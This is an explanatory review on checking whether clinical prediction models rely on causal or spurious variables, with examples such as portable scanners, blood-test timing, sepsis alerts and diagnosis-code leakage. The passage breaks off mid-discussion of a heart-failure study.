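# Checking Whether Clinical Prediction Models Rely on Causal or Spurious Variables

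## What does it mean for a clinical predictor to rely on a causal variable?

A clinical prediction model, or predictor, is a formula or computer program that takes data about a patient and returns a diagnosis, a risk or a forecast. The data may be laboratory values and diagnosis codes from a health record, the pixels of an X-ray, or the text of a doctor's notes. The outcome is what the developers want to predict, such as pneumonia, heart failure or death in hospital. Most new predictors are built with machine learning. Developers gather the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, and an algorithm adjusts the predictor until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible.

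That procedure does not separate the causes and signs of a disease from things that merely go along with it. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021), a survey of causal methods for text, notes that ordinary prediction tasks allow a model to use any statistical correlation, whatever causal relationship lies behind it. So a pneumonia predictor can be accurate because it detects the infection in the lungs or because it detects the kind of scanner that took the picture. The two kinds of predictor may score alike at the hospital that supplied the data, but their accuracy diverges when they are used at another hospital or when the first hospital buys new equipment.

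### A small causal graph

Researchers describe such differences with causal graphs. A causal graph is a drawing in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Here is one with four variables:

stained fingers ← smoking → lung cancer → shadow on the chest X-ray

If the outcome is lung cancer, smoking is a causal variable because changing how much people smoke, and letting the effects follow, changes their chance of getting the disease. A tumour's shadow on an X-ray is an anti-causal variable, meaning an effect of the outcome. Editing the X-ray would not change whether the patient has cancer, but the shadow is still excellent evidence of cancer because the tumour causes it. *Initial Results for Pairwise Causal Discovery Using Quantitative Information Flow* (2022) uses the same example, with cigarettes per year as the causal input and an X-ray as the anti-causal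 one.

Stained fingers are a spurious variable for predicting lung cancer. Tobacco yellows the skin of heavy smokers, so people with stained fingers get lung cancer more often than others, but the stains neither cause the cancer nor result from it. Smoking causes both, which makes it a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate without either causing the other. Whether a variable is causal or spurious depends on the outcome, so lung cancer would be a spurious variable in a model that predicts stained fingers.

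An arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call A a direct cause of B if forcing A to different values changes the likelihood of B while all else stays constant. Forcing A to a value a is called an intervention, written do(A = a), and it sets A regardless of what normally determines it. In the graph, an intervention deletes every arrow that points into A and leaves the others alone. A randomised trial does this physically, because a coin toss decides who gets the drug and the patient's age and severity of illness no longer do. Bleaching everyone's fingers would likewise remove the arrow from smoking to stains, but cancer rates would not change. Causal variables in the wider sense also include indirect causes, which act through something in between, as smoking causes cancer by damaging lung cells.

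Missing arrows make the stronger claims. As Feder and colleagues explain, an arrow from X to Y allows that X may cause Y, whereas the absence of an arrow rules it out. The small graph has no arrow from stains to cancer, and this has a consequence that one can look for in data: among people who smoke equally much, stains should give no further information about cancer. (With a crude record of smoking, such as yes or no, they still would, since stains also reveal how heavily a person smokes.)

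Selection can produce a spurious variable without any common cause. Suppose a hospital admits people for pneumonia or a broken leg and rarely for anything else, and the two conditions are unrelated in the town. An admitted patient without a broken leg very probably has pneumonia, because there are few other reasons for admission. Admission is a common effect, or collider, of the two conditions, and looking only at admitted patients creates a correlation between them that does not exist in the town.

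The meaning of "spurious" varies slightly between fields. In statistics it describes a correlation that is not causal, and *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both follow the phase of the moon. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a machine-learning survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that is associated with the correct label in the data but not predictive of it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects to such definitions because even a perfect correlation can be spurious. It also distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts, which many papers conflate: a spurious correlation is a property of the data and becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. For example, stained fingers in a dataset are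 a spurious variable, and they become a shortcut once a predictor uses them. It also asks researchers to stop using "confounder" to mean a shortcut and to reserve the word for a common cause.

### Causing the outcome and driving the output

Whether stains change the predictor's output is a separate question from whether they cause cancer in patients, and answering one does not answer the other.

*Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction* (Blöbaum and Shimizu, 2017) represents the true outcome Y and the prediction Ŷ as separate nodes in one graph. Arrows run to Y from its causes and to Ŷ from every input of the predictor, including inputs that are effects of Y in the patient. Changing an input can therefore change Ŷ without changing Y. If no other variable in the graph causes Y, changing an input may well change the diagnosis but cannot change the patient's disease.

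They give the example of a classifier that labels patients healthy or sick from the dose of a medicine, blood pressure and heart rate. If the dose has a large weight towards "healthy", a naive reader would conclude that the dose should be raised. But a higher dose may raise the patient's heart rate and blood pressure and do harm. The weight describes how the output changes with the dose when the other inputs are fixed, but in a patient the other inputs change with the dose.

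*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines a quantity for each of the two questions. For a predictor f, the functional relevance of an input is the largest possible value of |f(x) − f(x′)|, where x and x′ are two sets of patient data that differ only in that input. If this is zero, the predictor ignores the input. Calculating it requires only f, and no facts about disease. The causal relevance of a variable X does not depend on f. It is the largest distance between P(Y | do(X = x)) and P(Y | do(X = x′)), the distributions of the outcome after an intervention sets X to one value or another.

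A third quantity is the association between X and Y in a dataset of past patients. Raskutti and colleagues prove that "no association" and "no causal effect" are equivalent if X was assigned purely at random and two technical conditions hold. The recorded outcome must be the one that would have occurred if X had been forced to its recorded value, and the random assignment must have been able to produce every value of X being considered. Most variables in ordinary health data, such as smoking, are not randomly assigned, so the proof does not apply to them.

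*Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) uses "variable" for the quantity in the world and "feature" for the number that goes into the model. The two normally have the same value, but changing the variable is different from changing the feature. A causal variable can also affect the output of a predictor that doesn't take it as an input. For example, an X-ray predictor has no input for smoking, but smoking affects its output by causing a tumour that appears as a shadow on the image.

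A predictor can also be right to respond to something with no connection to the disease. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who ignores instructions and eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified model, 15% of patients have diabetes, and

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate intake + 40 (if diabetic) + random noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Consider a reading of 135. After an average breakfast, with an intake of 60, a healthy person would measure about 109 and a diabetic about 149, so the reading points to diabetes, with a probability of about 66% by this equation. After a very large breakfast, with an intake of 110, a healthy person would measure about 129, and the same reading of 135 leaves a probability below 0.1%.

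In this model, breakfast neither causes diabetes nor results from it, and the two are uncorrelated across all patients. But breakfast explains part of the glucose reading, so an accurate predictor lowers its risk estimate when breakfast was large. Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a prediction among its inputs, therefore show that eating more carbohydrates lowers the predicted risk. This correctly describes a good predictor but would be absurd as dietary advice. Martin and Haufe point out that the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these two readings, which requires knowing the causal graph, diabetes → glucose ← breakfast.

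*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that score inputs in this way, reports that published applied papers have made this mistake, treating such scores as showing which feature matters more for the underlying phenomenon. The word "causal" in a title doesn't guarantee that a paper measures causes of that phenomenon either. *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) estimates how much a symptom in a clinical note changes the disease that a model predicts. This is an effect on the model, and the paper states that estimating it differs from ordinary causal inference.

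A full check must identify which variables the predictor relies on and which cause the outcome, then compare the two. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) argues that medical experts could judge a predictor by whether the inputs that change its output match the direct causes they already know, provided that an input's effect on the output reflects a direct cause. In general, it need not. *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction* (2025) attempts a comparison on health records by ranking variables by their importance to the predictor and again by their estimated causal strength. It also separates variables that cause heart failure from those that heart failure causes. The reliability of the causal ranking depends on how well causes can be inferred from such records.

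### Why "causal feature" means something else for images

For images, it is not useful to ask literally whether a predictor relies on causes of the disease, because the image is usually an effect of the disease. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes causal prediction, which goes from cause to effect, from anti-causal prediction, which goes from effect to cause. Its example of anti-causal prediction is recognizing a handwritten digit, where the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image and the program infers the intended digit from it. Diagnosing melanoma from a photograph is also anti-causal, because the melanoma changes the look of the skin that the camera records. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) compares patterns in a brain scan to symptoms such as the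 tremor of Parkinson's disease.

No pixel causes a disease, so a rule that image predictors must rely on causes of the outcome would exclude every image feature. Papers on medical imaging still use the term "causal features". In *CROCODILE*, Carloni, Tsaftaris and Colantonio (2024) apply it to the patchy clouding of the lungs that is typical of pneumonia, and call the metal tokens in the corners of chest X-rays spurious. But pneumonia causes the clouding, so the clouding is an anti-causal variable. In these papers, a "causal" feature is in effect a trace of the disease rather than of the equipment or the hospital. The sensible question for an image feature is whether the disease produced it through the patient's body.

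The phrase about the body matters because a disease can also affect an image through a hospital's habits. If doctors pick a portable scanner because a patient has pneumonia and cannot walk, the look of the portable image is, strictly, an effect of pneumonia. But those habits differ between hospitals far more than patients' lungs do.

The source of the labels also matters. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing could not have changed a melanoma label that came from a biopsy, so the prediction is anti-causal. If a dermatologist rated the image by eye as "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", editing could have changed the rating. In that case the image causes the label, and a predictor trained on it learns to reproduce the dermatologist's judgement, including the influence of any irrelevant details.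 Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may have seen blood tests as well as the scan.

Clinical notes resemble images in this respect. Feder and colleagues describe a predictor that reads notes from several hospitals and gives weight to formatting marks. Both the patient's condition and the hospital's house style shape the text. Some hospitals also see the condition more often than others, so style correlates with diagnosis and the hospital is a confounder. They would ask whether the predictor's output changes if the hospital changes but the patient's true condition does not.

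### A worked example with a portable scanner

Each hospital in that example is an environment, meaning a setting with its own distribution of data. A time period or a group of patients can also be an environment. Shortcuts cause problems when a predictor is moved from one environment to another, and simple arithmetic shows how large those problems can be.

Suppose researchers collect chest images from 1,000 patients at one hospital, 500 ill and 500 well. Most of the ill patients come from a ward with a portable scanner, and most of the well patients come from a clinic with a fixed one. The portable scanner took 95% of the images of ill patients and 5% of the images of well patients. A predictor that labels patients ill whenever their image came from the portable scanner is therefore right about 475 patients in each group, or 95% overall. A second predictor looks for a real sign of the disease,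 which is present in 85% of the ill patients and absent in 85% of the well ones, so it is right about 85% overall.

Two test sets change only the link between scanner and illness. In the balanced set, the portable scanner took half of the images of ill patients and half of the images of healthy patients. In the inverted set, it took 5% of the images of ill patients and 95% of the images of healthy patients.

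| Link between scanner and illness | Accuracy of "portable means ill" | Accuracy of the real sign |
|---|---|---|
| As at the first hospital | 95% | 85% |
| Removed (balanced) | 50% | 85% |
| Reversed (inverted) | 5% | 85% |

Testing the finished predictor on patients set aside before training does not guard against reliance on the scanner, because these held-out patients come from the same ward and the same clinic as the training patients. Among them, the scanner rule is wrong for 5% and the rule based on the real sign is wrong for 15%, so anyone who chooses by test accuracy will choose the scanner rule. Training also favors the scanner rule. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that models tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant feature is noisier than the spurious one, as it is here. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional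 Regression*, prove for a class of regression models that reliance on a spurious correlation trades off against error on new data from the training distribution, so learning the spurious correlation can improve the result of a held-out test.

Medical papers usually report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, with ties counting half. A value of 50% is chance, and a lower value means the predictor gets the order wrong more often than right. In the example, AUROC equals accuracy because each rule errs equally often on ill and well patients.

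In practice, predictors seldom use only one clue. Suppose that among ill patients the real sign is equally common on both machines, and that the same is true among well patients. The best possible predictor for the first hospital then ranks patients by scanner first and by the sign second. Its AUROC there is about 98%, higher than either clue gives alone, but it falls to about 68% on the balanced set and about 8% on the inverted set. This predictor would pass a test that checked only whether it responds to the real sign. Yet its yes-or-no diagnoses are identical to those of the scanner rule, because the sign is never strong enough to outweigh the scanner.

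A distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictor was trained on and the data it is used on. Castro and colleagues sort the shifts in medical imaging by what changes: the kind of patients, how common the disease is, how it shows in the body, how people label it, or the equipment that records it. The real sign keeps its 85% in the table because the example assumes that how the disease shows in the body doesn't change. That is often a reasonable assumption about biology, but if the disease takes a milder form elsewhere, a predictor that relies on a true trace of it will get worse too.

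Even if the sign itself is unchanged, the probability that a patient who has it is ill depends on how common the disease is. Where half the patients are ill, that probability is 85%. Where one in a hundred is ill, it is about 5%, and a predictor that still reports 85% will alarm many healthy people. Castro and colleagues point out that patients in routine use do not come with confirmed diagnoses, so a hospital may have no quick way to notice that its predictor has stopped working.

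## How do clinical data come to contain spurious correlations?

The portable scanner in the worked example became a clue to illness because of how one hospital ran its wards. Many correlations in real clinical data arise similarly, from decisions about whom to treat, which tests to order, when to record a diagnosis and whose records to keep. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* sorts spurious correlations by their origin. A world-induced correlation exists in the population itself, so collecting data on more patients will not remove it. A sampling-induced correlation exists only in the dataset, because its collectors sampled some combinations of features more often than others. The two are hard to separate in medicine because hospital care is both part of the world the data describe and part of the process that produces them.

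### Treatment that changes the outcome

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to estimate pneumonia patients' risk of death. Neural networks were the most accurate. Course slides by Verma and Gill (2021) report an AUROC of 86% for them and 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score. But a neural network has many interacting weights, which make it very hard to see what it has learned. The researchers judged the neural networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

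The team was worried by a rule that another model had learned from the same data. This model was less accurate, but people could read its rules, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes how the team took the rule to the doctors on the project. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the rule probably described a true pattern in the data. Most asthma patients who arrived with pneumonia probably went straight into hospital or even intensive care. They probably also paid more attention to their breathing and sought help sooner.

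Invented numbers show how this can make a risk factor look protective. Suppose pneumonia mortality on an ordinary ward is 20% for patients with asthma and 12% for patients without it, and that intensive care lowers these rates to 6% and 4%. Patients with asthma are at higher risk in both settings. But if 90% of them go to intensive care and only 10% of the others do, overall mortality is 7.4% with asthma and 11.2% without. A model trained on data that record asthma but not the type of care will associate asthma with a lower risk of death. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely do without intensive care would then send asthma patients to the ward, where 20% of them would die.

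Strictly, asthma is a causal variable in this example, because it changes how doctors treat the patient and therefore the chance of death. The predicted risk is correct for patients who continue to get the usual care, but it shouldn't be read as their risk without that care, which is what doctors need to know when they use the predictor to decide on care. So besides knowing that a variable is causal, one has to know the path by which it affects the outcome and whether using the predictor would change that path.

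A test on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients among them had received the same fast care. The doctors noticed it because one model had readable rules, and one of those rules seemed implausible to them. Their explanation was an informed opinion, and confirming it would require data on what care each patient received and how soon.

### The timing of a blood test

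A blood test enters a health record only if somebody orders it, and the decision to order it contains information about the patient. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) measured how informative that decision is for 272 common laboratory tests, using the records of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006. The outcome was whether the hospitals' records listed the patient as alive three years after that period ended.

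They first ignored the test results. For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), having had the test was correlated with survival after they adjusted for age, sex and race. For 211 of these tests, patients who had had the test were more likely to die. The other 22 were correlated with better survival and included tests that the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups, such as cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen.

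They then compared the result of a test with its timing. The timing consisted of the hour, the day of the week and, for patients who had had the same test before, the time since the previous one. The white blood cell count, which can rise with a bacterial infection and fall when the bone marrow fails, gave these survival rates:

| Normal result at an unusual time | Abnormal result at a routine time |
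|---|---|
| Ordered at 4 am: 85.4% | Ordered at 4 pm: 93.0% (low count), 91.4% (high count) |
| Ordered on a Sunday: 87.8% | Ordered on a Wednesday: 87.4% (low), 88.8% (high) |
| Less than a day after the previous count: 78.9% | At least a year after the previous count: 97.4% (low), 95.3% (high) |

Patients with a normal blood count at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely take blood in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient, so a test at that hour is a sign that the doctor was worried, even when the result is normal.

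The pattern was common across tests. Agniel and colleagues could build models from two consecutive measurements for 210 of them. In 174 of these, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than the result did in 118 of those 174 (68%), and the interval between the two tests was most often the best single variable. When they predicted readmission within 30 days instead, timing did better in 56 of 70 tests.

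We can tell without an experiment that the hour of a blood test does not affect survival three years later, though the two are correlated. Severe illness leads doctors to test at odd hours and also makes death more likely, so severity is a confounder and the hour is a spurious variable. Part of the correlation reflects where the patient was, because early-morning tests happen mostly on hospital wards, but some of it remained when Agniel and colleagues compared patients within the same kind of setting. Each of their models used one type of test and little else, so the study does not show how much a full clinical predictor would rely on timing. They also object to calling such effects noise, because the effects carry information about how sick a patient is.

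However, that information depends on local routine. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes how hospitals commonly draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for doctors' rounds. If a hospital started to test every inpatient at 4 am, the timing of those tests would no longer provide much information about the individual patient. The same review describes how researchers found a 24-hour rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients and attributed it to the body clock, but later work traced it at least partly to staff sampling the sicker patients more often.

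### Sepsis alerts before and after doctors act

Sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure, is a harder case because a model that predicts it is useful only if it warns doctors before they notice it themselves. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether one such model did this. Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, had built the model and sold it to hundreds of US hospitals. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes during their stay.

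The test data came from 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, and sepsis developed in 3,766 of them (4.9%). Kamran and colleagues noted when each patient first met the formal criteria for sepsis and when doctors first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement. Any of these orders suggests that the doctors already suspected sepsis, and in 85% of the stays with sepsis, one came before the patient met the criteria. For each stay, the researchers took the highest score before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier and recalculated the AUROC. They did the same for a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but none of the doctors' orders.

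| Scores included | AUROC of Epic's model | AUROC of the comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 87% | not reported |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 62% | 60% |
| Before doctors ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 47% | 51% |

Before doctors had acted, Epic's model ranked patients no better than chance. Among patients who triggered an alert in that period, 5% developed sepsis, about the same rate as among all patients in the study. The AUROC fell furthest, to 53%, when the cut-off was the order for a blood culture alone. Doctors may order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so this drop is consistent with the model picking up their suspicion.

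The fall alone does not prove that idea, because less information of every kind is available earlier in a stay. The median number of laboratory and medication orders was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. The comparison model, which had no access to orders, also got worse, by 9 percentage points, while Epic's model lost 15. The 6-point difference is better evidence of reliance on doctors' behaviour than the whole drop. Taking the highest score of a stay may also have lowered the figures for both models, because a patient who never develops sepsis can collect scores for days, and the highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few. Kamran and colleagues suspect that using antibiotics as an input contributed to the Epic model's poor result. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, that other organisations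 had studied the same model within different workflows and reported benefits for patients.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Its AUROC was 82% to 92% when they counted only predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 80% to 90% when they counted only those made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At the University of Michigan, where the first version had failed, the AUROC fell from 82% to 80%. The second version seems to depend much less than the first on orders that doctors have already placed. The first version remains in use, and Epic reported that more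 than 100 organisations had it as of August 2025.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report less reassuring results for the second version in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran it on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, with its scores hidden from doctors. Under the Sepsis-3 research definition, its AUROC was 89%, and it was no lower when they used only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. It fell to 75% when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. That might mean that the model uses signs of the suspicion that leads to a lactate test. But another measure of accuracy, which rises when a larger share of the patients have sepsis, went up from 24% to 38% in the same analysis. The lactate cut-off may therefore have changed which patients were in the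 comparison as well as how early the scores were.

The mix of patients also affects the reported AUROCs. About 68% of the encounters in Dutta and colleagues' data were emergency visits by people who then went home, few of whom had sepsis. These people are comparatively easy to tell apart from seriously ill inpatients. The AUROC was 89% overall but 75% among patients admitted through the emergency department. Wong and colleagues also included emergency visits, whereas Kamran and colleagues studied only inpatients, so part of the improvement from the first version to the second comes from the difference in patients. However, when Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, the second did better at every site.

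The definition of the outcome is a further problem. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone has ordered a culture of a body fluid and given antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis is neither suspected nor treated do not count as cases, so a predictor can do well by predicting what doctors will suspect. Moving the cut-off earlier cannot correct this, because doctors' later actions still determine who counts as a case. In the four health systems, the predictor was also live, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that made the patient a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that sepsis was no more common after the new version was introduced than before. Mass General Brigham avoided the risk by running its test silently.

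The Sepsis-3 definition also dates the onset of sepsis late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read case descriptions based on eight real patients. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Treatment given during those hours enters the record before the official onset, so a model trained on all the data from before that onset can learn from the treatment.

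### Diagnoses written after the fact

Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information about the outcome that would not be available at the time of prediction. The sepsis model's use of antibiotics is a partial example. Diagnosis codes can leak far more, because US hospitals assign codes from the *International Classification of Diseases* for billing, revise them during a stay and complete them only after the patient has left or died.

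*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, is found to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock, and several days later has a cardiac arrest and dies. On the first day, a model could have known only about the pain, but a research database lists all these diagnoses together in the record of a single admission. The paper then measures how well a model can predict outcomes from such diagnostic codes.

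The study used MIMIC-IV, a public database of emergency and intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital. It covered 422,534 admissions between 2008 and 2019, and patients died in 2.0% of them. Three standard types of model were trained to predict death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, without blood pressures or laboratory values, and tested on later admissions of patients who were not in the training data. Their AUROCs were between 97.1% and 97.6%, higher than those of published models that had used the same data and many more kinds of input.

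The codes with the most weight explain this success. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the predicted odds of death by about 220, brain death by about 113 and a palliative-care consultation by about 98. In a tree-based model, the most important code was for a do-not-resuscitate order. Superficial injury to the cornea, which has a less obvious link to death, ranked 17th in that model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors document such a minor injury only when a patient is fairly stable. If so, the code reflects the doctor's attention, as the hour of a blood test does.

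The objection to these codes is that they are recorded too late, whether or not they stand for causes of death. Cardiac arrest does cause death, but its code enters a patient's record only after the arrest, days too late to inform a warning at admission. Brain death is practically the same thing as the outcome. A check that compared a predictor's main variables with known causes of death would pass cardiac arrest, so a separate check of when each variable became known would also be necessary.

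To see how common the practice is, Ramadan and colleagues also collected 100 frequently cited studies that had built predictors from MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that admission as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against doing so. Ramadan and colleagues did not rebuild the 37 predictors without the codes, so their review does not show how much the codes inflated each result. Some codes, such as those for diabetes, may have inflated results less because they usually describe conditions that doctors already knew about from earlier visits.

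*Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission* (2020) relied on present-on-admission markers to keep only the diagnoses that doctors had recognised at admission, and it recommended excluding codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders. But the markers also depend on hindsight, because US billing rules have coders add them after assigning the diagnosis codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend selecting data by the time at which the record system stored them, which shows what information was available at the time of prediction. MIMIC does not store times for its diagnosis codes, so its users would have to take codes from earlier admissions.

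### Hospitals and machines

Traces of the hospital or scanner in a medical image become spurious variables when the disease is more common among patients at one hospital or on one scanner than another, which is usually the case. For example, emergency departments see more fractures than outpatient clinics, and specialised cancer centres receive different tumours from those that small hospitals treat.

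The effect can be large even when neither hospital does anything unusual. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of chest X-rays, and 30% of patients at the first hospital and 2% at the second have pneumonia. A rule that ignores the lungs and calls every image from the first hospital high-risk has an AUROC of 76% on the combined data. Within either hospital, its AUROC is 50%, because all patients there get the same score. Calculating the AUROC separately for each hospital therefore reveals such a rule, but randomly splitting the combined data into training and test patients does not.

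*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites real models for pneumonia and dementia that depended on variables such as hospital identifiers and image quality. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026), which presents software for detecting shortcuts, lists further cases from earlier research. In one, the model of the X-ray scanner strongly predicted whether a patient had a hip fracture. Scanners don't cause fractures, so the link must come from which patients staff send to which machine. Predictors that read scanned tissue slides can similarly rely on where a slide came from. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, and if they also differ in how often their patients' tumours carry a certain mutation, a predictor can use the colour of the stain as a clue to the mutation.

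Cajas and colleagues tested whether a patient's sex, age or race can be detected in the lists of numbers that neural networks produce from chest X-rays and pass on to a diagnostic step. They ran 2,000 X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, through seven networks and applied 13 detection methods to the output. Depending on the network, 6 to 8 of the methods gave a positive result for sex. However, three of the 13 always gave a positive result on artificial data that contained no such information. Of the other 10 methods, 3 to 5 gave a positive result for sex, and 3 or 4 did for age and for race.

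This is moderate evidence that X-ray networks encode patient characteristics such as sex and age. It isn't evidence that diagnoses based on these networks use that information, and sex and age can themselves affect disease risk. But if one group of patients is sicker in a dataset only because of how the hospital recruited them, a predictor could use group membership as a shortcut.

### Traces of care inside the image

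Sometimes a diagnosis correlates with an object that medical staff placed in the patient. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. Hospitals take further X-rays to check on the treatment, so many images labeled "pneumothorax" show a drain. Cajas and colleagues cite the drain as a documented shortcut for this diagnosis.

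Suppose the images of 60 out of 100 patients with pneumothorax show a drain. A predictor that recognises only drains finds those 60 patients, who have already been diagnosed and treated. It misses the 40 without a drain, including every undiagnosed patient. Measuring accuracy separately on patients without a drain reveals this failure, which overall accuracy hides.

The drain is strictly an effect of the disease, and it appears in the image because of a medical decision, as does the portable scanner that doctors choose because a patient cannot walk. The trapped air would be visible at any hospital, but the drain appears only after someone has made the diagnosis. The problem is therefore also one of timing, much like that of the palliative care codes in MIMIC.

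Photographs of skin contain similar traces. Dermatologists may lay a ruler next to a mole to measure it, and surgeons may draw around one in ink before removing it. Both are more likely when the doctor is already suspicious, so rulers and ink can become correlated with cancer. Cajas and colleagues mention rulers among the visible artefacts that medical image models can rely on, along with laterality markers, the letters that show which side of an X-ray is left or right. The style and position of these markers can vary between hospitals and so reveal where the image came from, even though the markers have no connection with the patient's health.

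### Who gets into the dataset

Spurious correlations can come from the choice of patients as well as from what a dataset contains about each one, as with the hospital that admitted people only for pneumonia or a broken leg. Researchers who work with health records often make such a choice unintentionally by requiring each patient to have enough data.

A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of laboratory results will have a sicker group than the hospital treats. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared the amount of data in the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia with the anaesthetists' rating of each patient's health, which starts at class 1 for the healthiest. Patients in class 4 had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as patients in class 1.

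Selecting patients who have enough data produces a sicker group, and it also creates a spurious correlation if something besides illness affects how much data a patient has. Suppose that 20% of the people in a region have a disease, and that half of the ill and half of the healthy live near the hospital. Ill people visit often wherever they live, and 90% of them have enough data. Among healthy people, 50% of those who live nearby have enough data, but only 10% of those who live far away do.

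| Out of 1,000 people | Ill, with enough data | Healthy, with enough data | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living near the hospital | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| Living far away | 90 | 40 | 69% |

Distance from the hospital is unrelated to the disease in the region, where 20% of people are ill in both groups, but living far away more than doubles the apparent risk in the dataset. Having enough data is a common effect of illness and distance, and the researcher linked the two by selecting on it. Tests on the selected patients alone cannot show that the link is spurious, because that requires information about the people the researcher left out.

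Selecting patients by diagnosis can also introduce bias. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, compared data from a pneumonia study in which the right answers were known with the results of selecting pneumonia patients from the records automatically. The automatic method came close overall, but mistakes about a minority of patients substantially changed the measured death rate. Narrowing the definition of a pneumonia patient improved the result, but Hripcsak and colleagues warn that a much narrower group may have biases of its own, which would be difficult to estimate.

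The recent evaluation of Epic's second sepsis model shows that selection also affects how accurate a predictor appears. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded scores from a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count was available yet, because those scores were unreliable. This excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The AUROCs of 82% to 92% therefore do not cover these patients, who became septic soonest after they arrived. The number excluded depends partly on how fast a hospital draws and analyses blood, so two hospitals with identical patients and the same predictor could report different accuracy.

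## Where can independent knowledge of the true causes come from?

The doctors who explained the asthma rule used knowledge that was not in the pneumonia data. Any check on whether a predictor relies on causes needs an outside source that identifies the causes of the outcome independently of the predictor and its training data. Researchers have used clinicians' judgement, drug trials, genetic studies, and simulated patients whose causal graph they wrote themselves. Clinicians can give an opinion on almost any variable, but their opinions are not measurements of its effect. Trials and genetic studies measure effects, but only for a few variables. Researchers know the causes in a simulation with certainty, but only for invented patients.

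### One clinician and 17,081 codes

In *Causal Regularization*, Bahadori, Chalupka and colleagues (2017) built a predictor of heart failure meant to favour causes and asked a clinician to judge the result. Their data, from the US health-care provider Sutter Health, covered 3,884 patients who had developed heart failure between the ages of 40 and 85 and 28,903 similar patients who had not, each matched to a patient who had. For each patient, they counted how often each of 17,081 codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures appeared in the 18 months before the diagnosis or, for patients without heart failure, before the matched patient's diagnosis.

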